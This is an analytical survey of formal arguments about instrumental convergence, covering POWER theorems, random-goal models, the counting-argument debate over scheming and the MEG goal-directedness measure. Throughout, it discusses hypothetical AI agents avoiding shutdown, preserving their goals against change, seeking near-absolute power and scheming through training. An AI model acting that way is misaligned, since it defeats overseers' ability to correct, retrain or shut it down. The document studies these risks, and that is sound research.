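| the lamp's whole history | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| the lamp's history and the button presses | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The device is the same in every row, but the agent's tendency to stay on varies with the type of goal. The tendency is moderate for goals about the final state, overwhelming for goals about everything the agent observes, and absent for goals about *action-observation histories*, which also include what the agent did. In the last row, each button press counts as a difference in outcome even when it affects nothing. An agent with a randomly chosen goal of this kind would press buttons in no recognisable pattern, because the sequence of presses with the highest utility is arbitrary.

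A critic had used a similar construction against POWER itself, adding a log of all the agent's actions to the state in any Markov decision process. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, so the possible states form a tree. If every state has the same number of actions, the tree looks the same from every state, so with independent, identically distributed rewards all states have equal POWER, including those in which the robot is off. The log affects nothing else in the environment, so the critic found it odd that adding one should make instrumental convergence disappear. An action log has a similar effect on empowerment.

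Turner accepted the mathematics but thought the log was artificial, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. A real security camera would show the same wreckage whatever the agent would have chosen. The critic replied that, instead of the agent being destroyed, its motors could be sealed in a box, where they keep moving but affect nothing outside. For practical purposes, the agent then has no more power than a destroyed one, but its choices still affect the complete physical state. In a deterministic and reversible world, the complete state already amounts to an action log.

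### Goals with structure

Turner's main reply was that real goals have structure. If we take reward functions about the lamp and transfer them to the unrolled tree, each still depends only on the lamp, so the tendency to stay on is as strong as before. It disappears only if we draw a new reward for every combination of lamp and log. Turner expected instrumental convergence to exist in practice because the goals people might give an agent are not randomly selected preferences over action logs.

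That view of goals is reasonable, because treating every detailed state equally would make an agent as likely to care about the pattern of heat in a motor as about whether a room is tidy. But the reply makes the tendency depend on a claim about which goals are plausible, which is close to the choice of distribution that permutation counting was supposed to avoid.

The critic suggested weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, probably with more weight on simple ones. The counting argument is much weaker under such a weighting. Suppose one reward function favours shutdown and 1,024 of its rearrangements favour survival. Specifying one of the 1,024 takes about 10 more bits. If weights halve with each extra bit, each rearrangement has about 1/1,024 of the original's weight, so together they only match it. A program that specifies a rearrangement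 must also contain instructions for finding suitable ones, and those may have to describe the environment. If the instructions take another 100 bits, we can conclude only that the reward functions favouring survival have at least about 2^(−100) times the weight of those favouring shutdown.

A defender of the theorems claimed that they would carry over to such a weighting with small changes, but withdrew the claim after this objection. Simple goals may still favour survival, but showing this would require examining which simple goals exist.

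### Retargetable decision-makers

The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal, which trained agents rarely are. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*. Suppose a decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between options A and B. It is retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If n different permutations do this and their results don't overlap, at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in each orbit lead to B or to a tie.

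Many procedures qualify. In the Pac-Man example with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that picks the highest reward survives in four of the six arrangements, and so does an agent that picks the lowest. A *satisficing* agent, which here chooses at random among endings worth at least 3, always survives in two arrangements and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. An agent that ignores rewards and picks an ending at random survives with probability 2/3 in every arrangement.

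This makes the result broader, but it also shows that the tendency has little to do with pursuing goals. These procedures tend to favor survival because it covers two endings and death covers one, so splitting death into three endings would reverse the tendency for all of them.

The choice of what to permute matters as much as the choice of states. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose every first move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If rewards are assigned to the first moves, an agent that picks the highest-reward move dies under at least four fifths of the permutations. If rewards are assigned to later outcomes, the agent tends to climb down, because surviving lets it reach many more of them.

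Another question is how often an agent would leave the first room. If any screen can have any reward, leaving is favoured by an enormous ratio, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. If the reward depends only on how much four kinds of item are worth, the guaranteed ratio is 3 to 1, because the first room contains only a key, while swords, torches and amulets lie beyond it. The rewards people write are usually closer to the second kind, with a few adjustable numbers, so the smaller ratio seems more relevant.

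A training method is retargetable only if it can learn the behaviour in question. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never picked up the first key in published experiments, so changing the value of the items could not have made it learn to leave the room. Better algorithms explore more and so are easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training would, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They list exceptions, including procedures that are retargetable only over actions and agents whose goals match human interests.

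In 2023, Turner added a much more critical note to his essay on histories. He stood by the essay's narrow technical claims but called it practically irrelevant to alignment. He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. In training, reward mostly determines how the algorithm adjusts the network, and the resulting system need not want reward or anything that resembles the reward function. On this view, we can learn little about trained systems from even a correct count of reward functions unless we also know which goals, if any, training on each one produces. The 2022 paper avoids the assumption of optimality, but it acknowledges that its step from different rewards to different internal goals is speculative.

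### Power that depends on what people can do

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win. In their example, an agent can easily reach either of two outcomes from one state. A second state leads to three outcomes, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the second state has higher POWER, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But an agent that only knows how to reach the easy outcome can expect just 1/2 from that state. They therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows.

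*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds such limits into an earlier version of their goal-based measure of human power. For each goal, a model predicts what a person with that goal would do, accounting for mistakes, habits and social norms. The model assumes people prepare for the worst action the AI has not ruled out, so the AI can give them more power by making commitments.

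Their goals are events that either happen or don't, such as the room being tidy. Success at each goal is therefore a probability from 0 to 1, so a goal can't be given more weight by assigning it a reward of 10 instead of 1. Their formula also sums over goals, whereas POWER averages. Suppose a person can be sure of attaining any one of four goals, and someone adds 96 unattainable ones to the list. The average success rate falls from 100% to 4%, but their measure of power stays at 2 bits.

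Defining goals as events, which can cover many states, helps when a more detailed model splits those states. Heitzig and Potham warn in a footnote that goals consisting of single states "would not behave well under world model refinements". Suppose a person can choose any of four outcomes, and a more detailed model splits each into two equally likely variants that the person can't control. With single-state goals there are now eight goals, each attainable with probability ½. If the formula squares the probabilities, as Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 8 × ¼ = 2, and the person's power, its base-2 logarithm, falls from 2 bits to 1. If the person could also choose the variant, power would rise to 3 bits. If the goals remain the four original events, power stays at 2 bits whether or not the person can choose the variant, because either variant counts as success.

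The result still depends on the list of goals. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms. The first, neutrality, requires power to depend only on how many goals are attainable to each degree, not on which goals those are. This again weights goals equally, but someone has chosen which goals to include. For an AI that gradually learns what people want, they also suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over the AI's changing beliefs about people's goals. The weights would then be predictions that evidence could correct.

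## Random goals in arguments for instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. In Nick Bostrom's formulation, means such as survival, resources and technology raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Whether a range of goals is wide depends on how the goals are weighted. Orbit counting gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function. In more recent work, the question is what an agent would do if its goals were random, so the weighting is a probability distribution.

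### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts with a finite list of worlds, which are the ways things could turn out for all the agent knows. The agent's desires give each world a number. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if our probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value.
- A world is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short by it.
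- The values are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about the others.

Gallow assigns probabilities to an agent's possible goals but not to the decisions it might face, because Gallow knows of no natural way to do so for all possible decisions. Each result therefore takes the decision as given.

An agent with random desires that faces a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer calculating digits of π as seizing a power station. Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more options or makes choices in sequence.

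*Leaving less to chance.* This result also assumes that all the values follow the same bell curve. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of their values, so it tends to be less extreme than that of an act that leads to one world for certain. The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of its possible worlds. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, and acts B and C are each a coin flip between two other worlds. A is then best with probability 36.6%, and B and C with probability 31.7% each.

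Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a single world. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times in three.

Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. Waiting on the first day leaves four prizes to choose from. If goals are random, so that each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, then four agents in five will pass up the first prize.

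Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may leave more to chance, because the agent can't predict what it will choose once it is smarter. A bias towards having more choices later isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan in advance will probably play. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

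### When similar worlds have similar values

A reader objected that the independence condition is badly wrong in practice. Someone who likes a tidy room with red curtains will probably like the same room with blue ones. The table shows what happens to each result if we keep Gallow's other conditions but let the values of similar worlds be correlated.

| Result | Independent values | Similar worlds valued similarly |
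|---|---|---|
| Either of two acts is equally likely to be better | 1/2 | still 1/2 if reversing all likes and dislikes is equally probable |
| Each of three acts has some minimum chance of being best | at least 1/4 | can be 0 |
| A, the act that leaves less to chance, is best | 36.6% | depends on which worlds are similar |
| Keeping one's desires is better | 2/3 | from about 1/2 to 3/4 |
| Waiting for later prizes is better | 4/5 | can fall to about 1/2 |

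The minimum in the second row comes from Gallow's proof that each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). But if the acts are painting a wall white, grey or black, and the agent's liking for a colour rises or falls steadily with its darkness, grey is never best.

How much an act leaves to chance depends on how finely the model divides the worlds, and this affects the bias against chance. Suppose a more detailed model divides A's single world into ten equally likely variants that differ only in where a cup stands. If the variants' values are independent, A's probability of being best falls from 36.6% to 27.7%, because independence makes the cup's position matter as much as any other difference between worlds. If the values have a correlation of 0.9, the probability falls only to 36.2%.

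The bias toward preserving desires depends on which similarities between outcomes matter to the agent. Among agents that care about the prize and hardly at all about changes to their desires, three in four do better by keeping their desires. Half of these agents prefer b and need their present desires to get it. The other half get a either way, and their slight preferences about whether their desires change split evenly. If agents care mainly about whether their desires change, the prize hardly matters and the bias nearly disappears. Waiting also loses most of its advantage if the last four prizes are nearly identical scarves.

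Neither bias reverses, however, as long as any two worlds are equally likely to be preferred. Any one of several worlds beats another world half the time, so the best of them beats it at least that often. The objection is right about independence, but it undermines the size of these two biases more than their direction.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does not assume independence. Its agents maximize expected utility in decision trees with finitely many outcomes, and their utilities lie between 0 and 1. Tarsney counts a result only if it holds for every distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions. The distribution must be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability. It must be *regular*, meaning that it gives positive probability to every region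 of utility functions with positive volume. And it must give probability zero to agents that value all outcomes equally.

Symmetry still implies that the average difference in value is the same for every pair of outcomes. A tidy room with red curtains is no closer in value, on average, to the same room with blue curtains than to a burnt-down house, so the objection about similar worlds applies here too.

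Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. He defines four ways for position A to give more power than position B:

| A's lotteries | A random agent choosing between A and B |
|---|---|
| include all of B's and others | is more likely to choose A |
| surround B's in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| include all of B's and others, once some outcomes trade places | is at least as likely to choose A |
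| surround B's, once some outcomes trade places | is more likely to choose A |

A's lotteries surround B's if the agent at A could take any lottery available at B and shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other. More money or computing power might let an agent do roughly this. Survival fits the first row if a dead agent has only one lottery and a living agent could get that lottery by doing nothing.

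Gallow had warned that defining power as an ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks makes it trivial that power is valuable, since birthday candles without drawbacks are valuable in the same sense. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also bear on what an agent would give up. If A's lotteries surround B's, almost every random agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get A instead of B. He concedes that real options rarely surround one another this way, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

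### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents under all the distributions he allows. For example, there could be four outcomes and two kinds of influence. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

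| Agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (hates one outcome) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (likes one outcome) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants help getting the best. Some distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions consist almost entirely of agents that are easy to please, and others almost entirely of agents that are hard to please. So if we know only that the goals are random in his sense, we can't tell which of the two kinds of influence most agents would choose.

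A more specific distribution gives an answer, but the answer can depend on which variable is assumed to be uniform. An agent prefers the veto when its two middle utilities add up to more than its best and worst combined. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent prefers the veto exactly half the time. If the square roots of the utilities are uniform instead, the probability falls to 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, and most agents choose the boost. Both distributions meet Tarsney's conditions, and they differ in the same way as a uniform side length and a uniform face area in the cube factory.

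### Near-absolute power

The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty is an exception. An agent with this ability can obtain every lottery over outcomes, so no other position is better for it, whatever its goals. This holds for each utility function separately, so the argument doesn't require weighting goals.

Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. On a scale where each agent's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, the ability to bring about any chosen outcome with probability 0.99 is worth at least 0.99. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.6 would accept a 39% chance of its worst outcome to get that ability, while one whose prospects are worth 0.98 would accept only about 1%. The weighting of goals therefore matters again when agents must take risks to gain power, because it determines how many of them are already nearly satisfied.

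Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He leaves open how an agent's attitude to seeking power would matter, but suggests that if we know nothing about that attitude, aversion is no more likely than attraction. This assumption also relies on the principle of indifference, and developers who train AI systems to defer to people are trying to make aversion more likely than attraction.

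### From useful to pursued

Power can be useful for a goal without being worth what it takes to get it. Gallow's example is a person who could use a billion dollars but won't spend a lifetime trying to earn it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that certain means would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue those means, and that many agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third, but Thorstad finds that its leading defences support only weaker claims. He says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

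He argues that the dependence on states creates a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. Suppose we replace an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, orbit counting implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make an agent safe by adding enough harmless states. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all those states about equally, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do.

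Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values is a poor guide to the values it could easily have had. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one that a slightly different upbringing would have produced. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. This seems a decisive objection to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting rearrangements of its values.

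His positive case is weaker. He expects capable systems to learn better values than the counts would imply, and reports that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused for sensible moral reasons. An answer in conversation shows that a model can recognise what people would find monstrous, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system will do when it acts on its own for a long time. Tarsney notes, however, that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

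### The same goals in another description

If there are finitely many worlds and their values are independent and identically distributed, renaming the worlds doesn't change the distribution. But a distribution that gives similar worlds similar values has to be defined in terms of the worlds' features, and a distribution that is uniform over one set of features can be very uneven over another.

Suppose a world consists of two switches, and the agent controls only the right-hand one. We could describe the world by whether each switch is on, and give each of these two features an independent random weight in the agent's utility. The agent then always wants its switch on, or always wants it off. We could also describe the world by whether the left switch is on and whether the two switches match. An agent with random weights on these features always copies the left switch or always does the opposite.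 Both descriptions identify the world completely, but to someone who thinks of the switches separately, an agent that copies seems to have an oddly specific wish to coordinate.

The same objection applies to whole theories of physics. If goals are spread evenly over the states of quantum mechanics, an agent might build quantum computers. An observer who knows only Newtonian physics might not recognise them as computers, and might infer that the agent has a strong and unusual preference for those arrangements of matter. Goals spread evenly over Newtonian states would rarely favour those arrangements. How often a random agent ends up with more computing power can therefore depend on the physical theory used to define the goals.

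*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares random goals to the random chords of Bertrand's paradox. On this view, a space of goals is a projection of something much more complicated, and it can distort proportions as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A commenter replied that human-friendly goals have a tiny share of almost any reasonable projection unless someone deliberately builds them in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and drew an analogy to evolution. A vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The commenter seems right that we shouldn't expect friendly goals if goals are picked at random, but evolution and training don't pick at random.

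### The counting-argument dispute

Some arguments about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, also count goals. One argument, from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so training will probably produce one.

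Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. A neural network that has learned addition must give the right sums on new problems, whereas one that has memorised its examples can give any answers, so there are "more" networks that memorise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those examples is useless on the remaining pairs, but trained networks do generalise. Training can also reach bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their examples almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to such solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

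Critics replied that the parody should count parameter settings rather than functions, because training adjusts a network's parameters and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule takes 100 bits, which leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 settings implement the rule. Memorising the examples takes 500 bits, and the other 500 can encode arbitrary answers to new problems, which gives 2^500 different functions with one setting each. The memorising functions outnumber the general rule by 2^500 to 1, but the rule has 2^400 times as many settings as all of them combined.

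This answers the parody of the counting argument, but it also changes the argument. Weighting each function by the number of parameter settings that produce it favours simple functions, much as the universal prior does, so the number of possible goals matters less by itself. Carlsmith's critics and defenders then have to ask which goals are simple for a network. One defender pointed out that a short program could take its goal from random bits in memory, and that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal. Good performance would then do little to favour the intended goal.

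Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody shows that one way of counting fails, but that isn't enough to support such a low figure. The rest of their case depends on less certain claims about how networks learn, such as a bias against behaviour that changes sharply in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith makes a looser version of the argument, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and so the possibility deserves real weight. Even this version can't yield a probability without evidence about those biases.

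### The distribution that training produces

The reader who objected to independence drew a stronger conclusion, that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one the actual training process produces. This distribution has a clear advantage over the alternatives, because researchers can train many systems and use the results to correct a mistaken weighting.

A reply to Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how much the distribution depends on the details of training. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they placed the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it. The game, the reward and the space of possible goals were the same both times. Agents this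 simple can't scheme, so the fix may not carry over to systems that understand they are in training.

The distribution therefore depends on the particular training procedure, including its data, reward and random initialization. These details are settled once a laboratory has specified a system, but for future systems they are partly a forecast of what developers will do, and people can disagree about that forecast as much as about a prior. Relying on training also removes the original attraction of the thesis, which was that it required no knowledge of how anyone would build the agent.

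Training also produces networks, and an observer still has to attribute a goal to each one. Belrose and Pope regard goals as summaries of patterns in behaviour, with no further fact about what an agent's goal is. In game levels where the coin always lies on the right, "go right" and "get the coin" summarize the agent's behaviour equally well. On this view, whether most agents in a trained population want coins depends on which other levels the observer includes and how the observer scores competing goals as explanations.

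## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) scores how well a goal explains behaviour. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Assuming that a mouse wants cheese lets us predict its turns in a maze, while assuming that a planet wants to stay in its orbit adds nothing to what physics predicts.

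*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs or as an agent that optimizes a function. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each description, which requires prior weights on both rules and goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al.) introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which instead compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on uniformly random choice, a base measure that gives every available action equal weight.

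### The definition step by step

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy can attain. Here these range from −1, for always moving away, to 1, for always moving towards the cheese.
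2. For each level, find the policy with the highest entropy that attains it. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Treat each of these policies as a prediction of the real one, and take the most accurate. The score is how much its average log probability exceeds that of uniform choice.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 give each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions, from uniform choice at β = 0 to always choosing a best action as β grows without limit. With n actions,

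MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)],

where π_β is the predicted policy and the average E is over what the real policy does. If there are several decisions, their gains are added.

The best prediction for this mouse gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.72 bits, compared with −1 for uniform choice, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

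If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would score 0.82 bits. Doubling all the utilities would raise its score to 0.97 bits without changing its preferences. Letting β vary removes this dependence on the arbitrary scale of utility.

For a single decision, the best prediction always has the same expected utility as the real policy, and MEG equals the prediction's KL divergence from uniform choice. The prediction is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution, so MEG in this case is Garrabrant's measure in the form D(q‖p), with random choice as the default distribution. MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. The same is true in a Markov decision process when the utility function is known.

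### Unknown goals

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any candidate utility function achieves. The user chooses *target variables*, and the candidates are all the utility functions that depend on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only cases are that the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care.

If the target is the mouse's final position instead, even a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0, because it ends up on the left and right equally often, as a random mouse would. For the same reason, an assistant that does whatever people ask may show no goal unless the target includes their instructions.

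At the other extreme, if the target includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kosoy's definition penalises such goals for their complexity, whereas MEG relies on the user to keep actions out of the target. A target that records the effects of each action in enough detail has the same problem.

### Proved properties

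*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high for the goal of getting the cheese as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random if users want to distinguish the two cases.

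In its basic form, the score is never negative and is at most the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. Choosing uniformly scores 0, while a policy that is the only best one, or the only worst one, scores the maximum. Ten decisions with four options each allow up to 20 bits. Larger problems allow higher scores because they give more opportunity to see evidence of a goal, but modelling the same behaviour as twice as many decisions can therefore double the maximum.

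Researchers testing language models have used other scales. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also scores random choice as 0, but it scores an agent that makes full use of its capabilities as 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures distance from the optimal policy.

A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. This holds for a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, though Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question whether it does in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Every policy gives the mouse the same expected utility, so the only prediction is uniform choice. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that 0 is the highest possible score in such cases. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether a mouse in an empty maze is looking for cheese.

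The last result compares an agent's scores for a means and an end. If a robot can wake someone only by switching on a lamp, its score for goals about the lamp is at least as high as its score for goals about the sleeper. To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues give each state of the lamp the average utility of what follows from it, which turns any goal about the sleeper into an equivalent goal about the lamp. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in the agent's early effects, provided that the agent influences the goal only through those effects.

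### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the unknown-goal score, a small neural network represented the candidate utility functions over squares. The scores are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

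| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

A larger goal region mostly lowered the score for the true reward, because more policies do well when the task is easy. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the true reward does.

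The score for the true reward was far lower when even a tenth of the actions were random. This score depends only on average reward, so a much more random policy must have been able to earn the same average. The search for an unknown goal can also miss the best candidate. In the first row it found a score of 34.3, although the true reward gives 37.8, so the unknown-goal scores are only lower bounds.

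### Splitting actions

Uniform choice gives equal weight to each action in the model, so the score depends on how the model divides behavior into actions. Suppose a mouse can press button A, which delivers cheese, or button B, which does nothing, and it always presses A. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts A with certainty, while uniform choice gives A a probability of ½, so the score is 1 bit.

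If we split B into three actions that all do nothing, uniform choice gives A a probability of only ¼, and the score rises to 2 bits. If we instead split A into three actions that all deliver cheese, and the mouse always takes the first, the score falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. If we assume the mouse wants cheese, we can predict that it will take one of these three actions but not which one, so we give the first a probability of ⅓, compared with ¼ under uniform choice.

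| Actions in the model | Cheese every time | Cheese 80% of the time | Cheese half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 0.28 | 0 |
| A and three versions of B | 2 bits | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| three versions of A, and B | 0.42 bits | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The mouse in the last column flips a coin to choose between cheese and no cheese. Splitting either action makes this mouse look slightly purposeful. It gets cheese more often than random choice would if B is split and less often if A is split, and MEG counts either difference as evidence of a goal.

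For a policy that always takes a best action in a single decision, MEG equals Yudkowsky's optimization power when the outcomes are the actions and each action has equal weight. Splitting an action therefore affects both measures in the same way.

All of these numbers are defensible if the actions are separate buttons that a mouse with no goal would press equally often. Getting cheese every time is then stronger evidence of a goal when only one of the four buttons gives cheese than when three do. Giving no credit for always pressing the first cheese button is also defensible, because wanting cheese doesn't explain that habit. If the candidate goals included a preference for that button, the score would be 2 bits.

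The numbers are much harder to defend if the split exists only in the description. If a better camera starts recording which third of button B the mouse touches, we have no reason to expect a random mouse to press B more often. The solution is to divide B's original weight among its three versions and use these weights instead of uniform choice in both the predictions and the comparison. The mouse that always gets cheese then scores 1 bit in every row. In the last row, for example, the first version of A has probability ⅓ under the goal and ⅙ under the base measure.

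### Duplicate options

Researchers who model human choices call this the *duplicates problem*. A common model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(reward), the same form as MEG's predictions. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model predicts that people go left half the time. If we add two more routes that are almost identical to the one on the right, the model predicts that people go left only a quarter of the time.

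An experiment with 77 people recruited online tested whether duplicating a route makes people more likely to choose its side. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When there were three on the right, 41% of a second group of 37 people went left. The standard model predicted 23% for this second group, while the proposed model, which gives less weight to options that resemble many others, predicted 47.5%. Because the second group was small, duplicates may still have had a moderate effect, but people didn't treat each one as a fully separate option.

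Weighting by similarity requires a way to measure similarity. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) use the consequences of actions instead. Many learning algorithms reward an agent for varying its actions, which makes it visit a state too often if several actions lead there. Baram and colleagues reward variety in the next state. In a deterministic world, this amounts to merging all actions that have the same result.

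The same step would merge the three versions of B and restore MEG's original 1 bit. However, whether two actions have the same result depends on how the state is described. If the state records which part of the button the mouse touched, the three versions stay separate. Similarly, a duplicate button has no effect on empowerment unless the sensors can distinguish the buttons.

### The variables in the causal model

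Computing MEG requires drawing a causal model and specifying which variables are decisions and which are targets. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify the decisions by experiment. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, if a mouse usually finds cheese on the right, an experimenter can move the cheese to the left and give the mouse time to learn. The mouse counts as an agent if it starts going left, but a rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

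Unlike this test, MEG requires a weighting of actions, and it can misclassify the rock as an agent. If the model represents the rock's size as a decision with 100 equally weighted options, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores 6.6 bits.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. In their example, the variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness, the blueprint is still a decision, but the goal is a particular kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable. Kenton and colleagues add that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether the method finds any agents.

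*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also criticises Kenton and colleagues' method because its result depends on whether the model includes *mechanism variables*, which describe how the ordinary variables depend on each other. The method finds an agent in a model of a mouse only if the model includes them. MEG gives the same score either way, but that score still depends heavily on the choice of targets.

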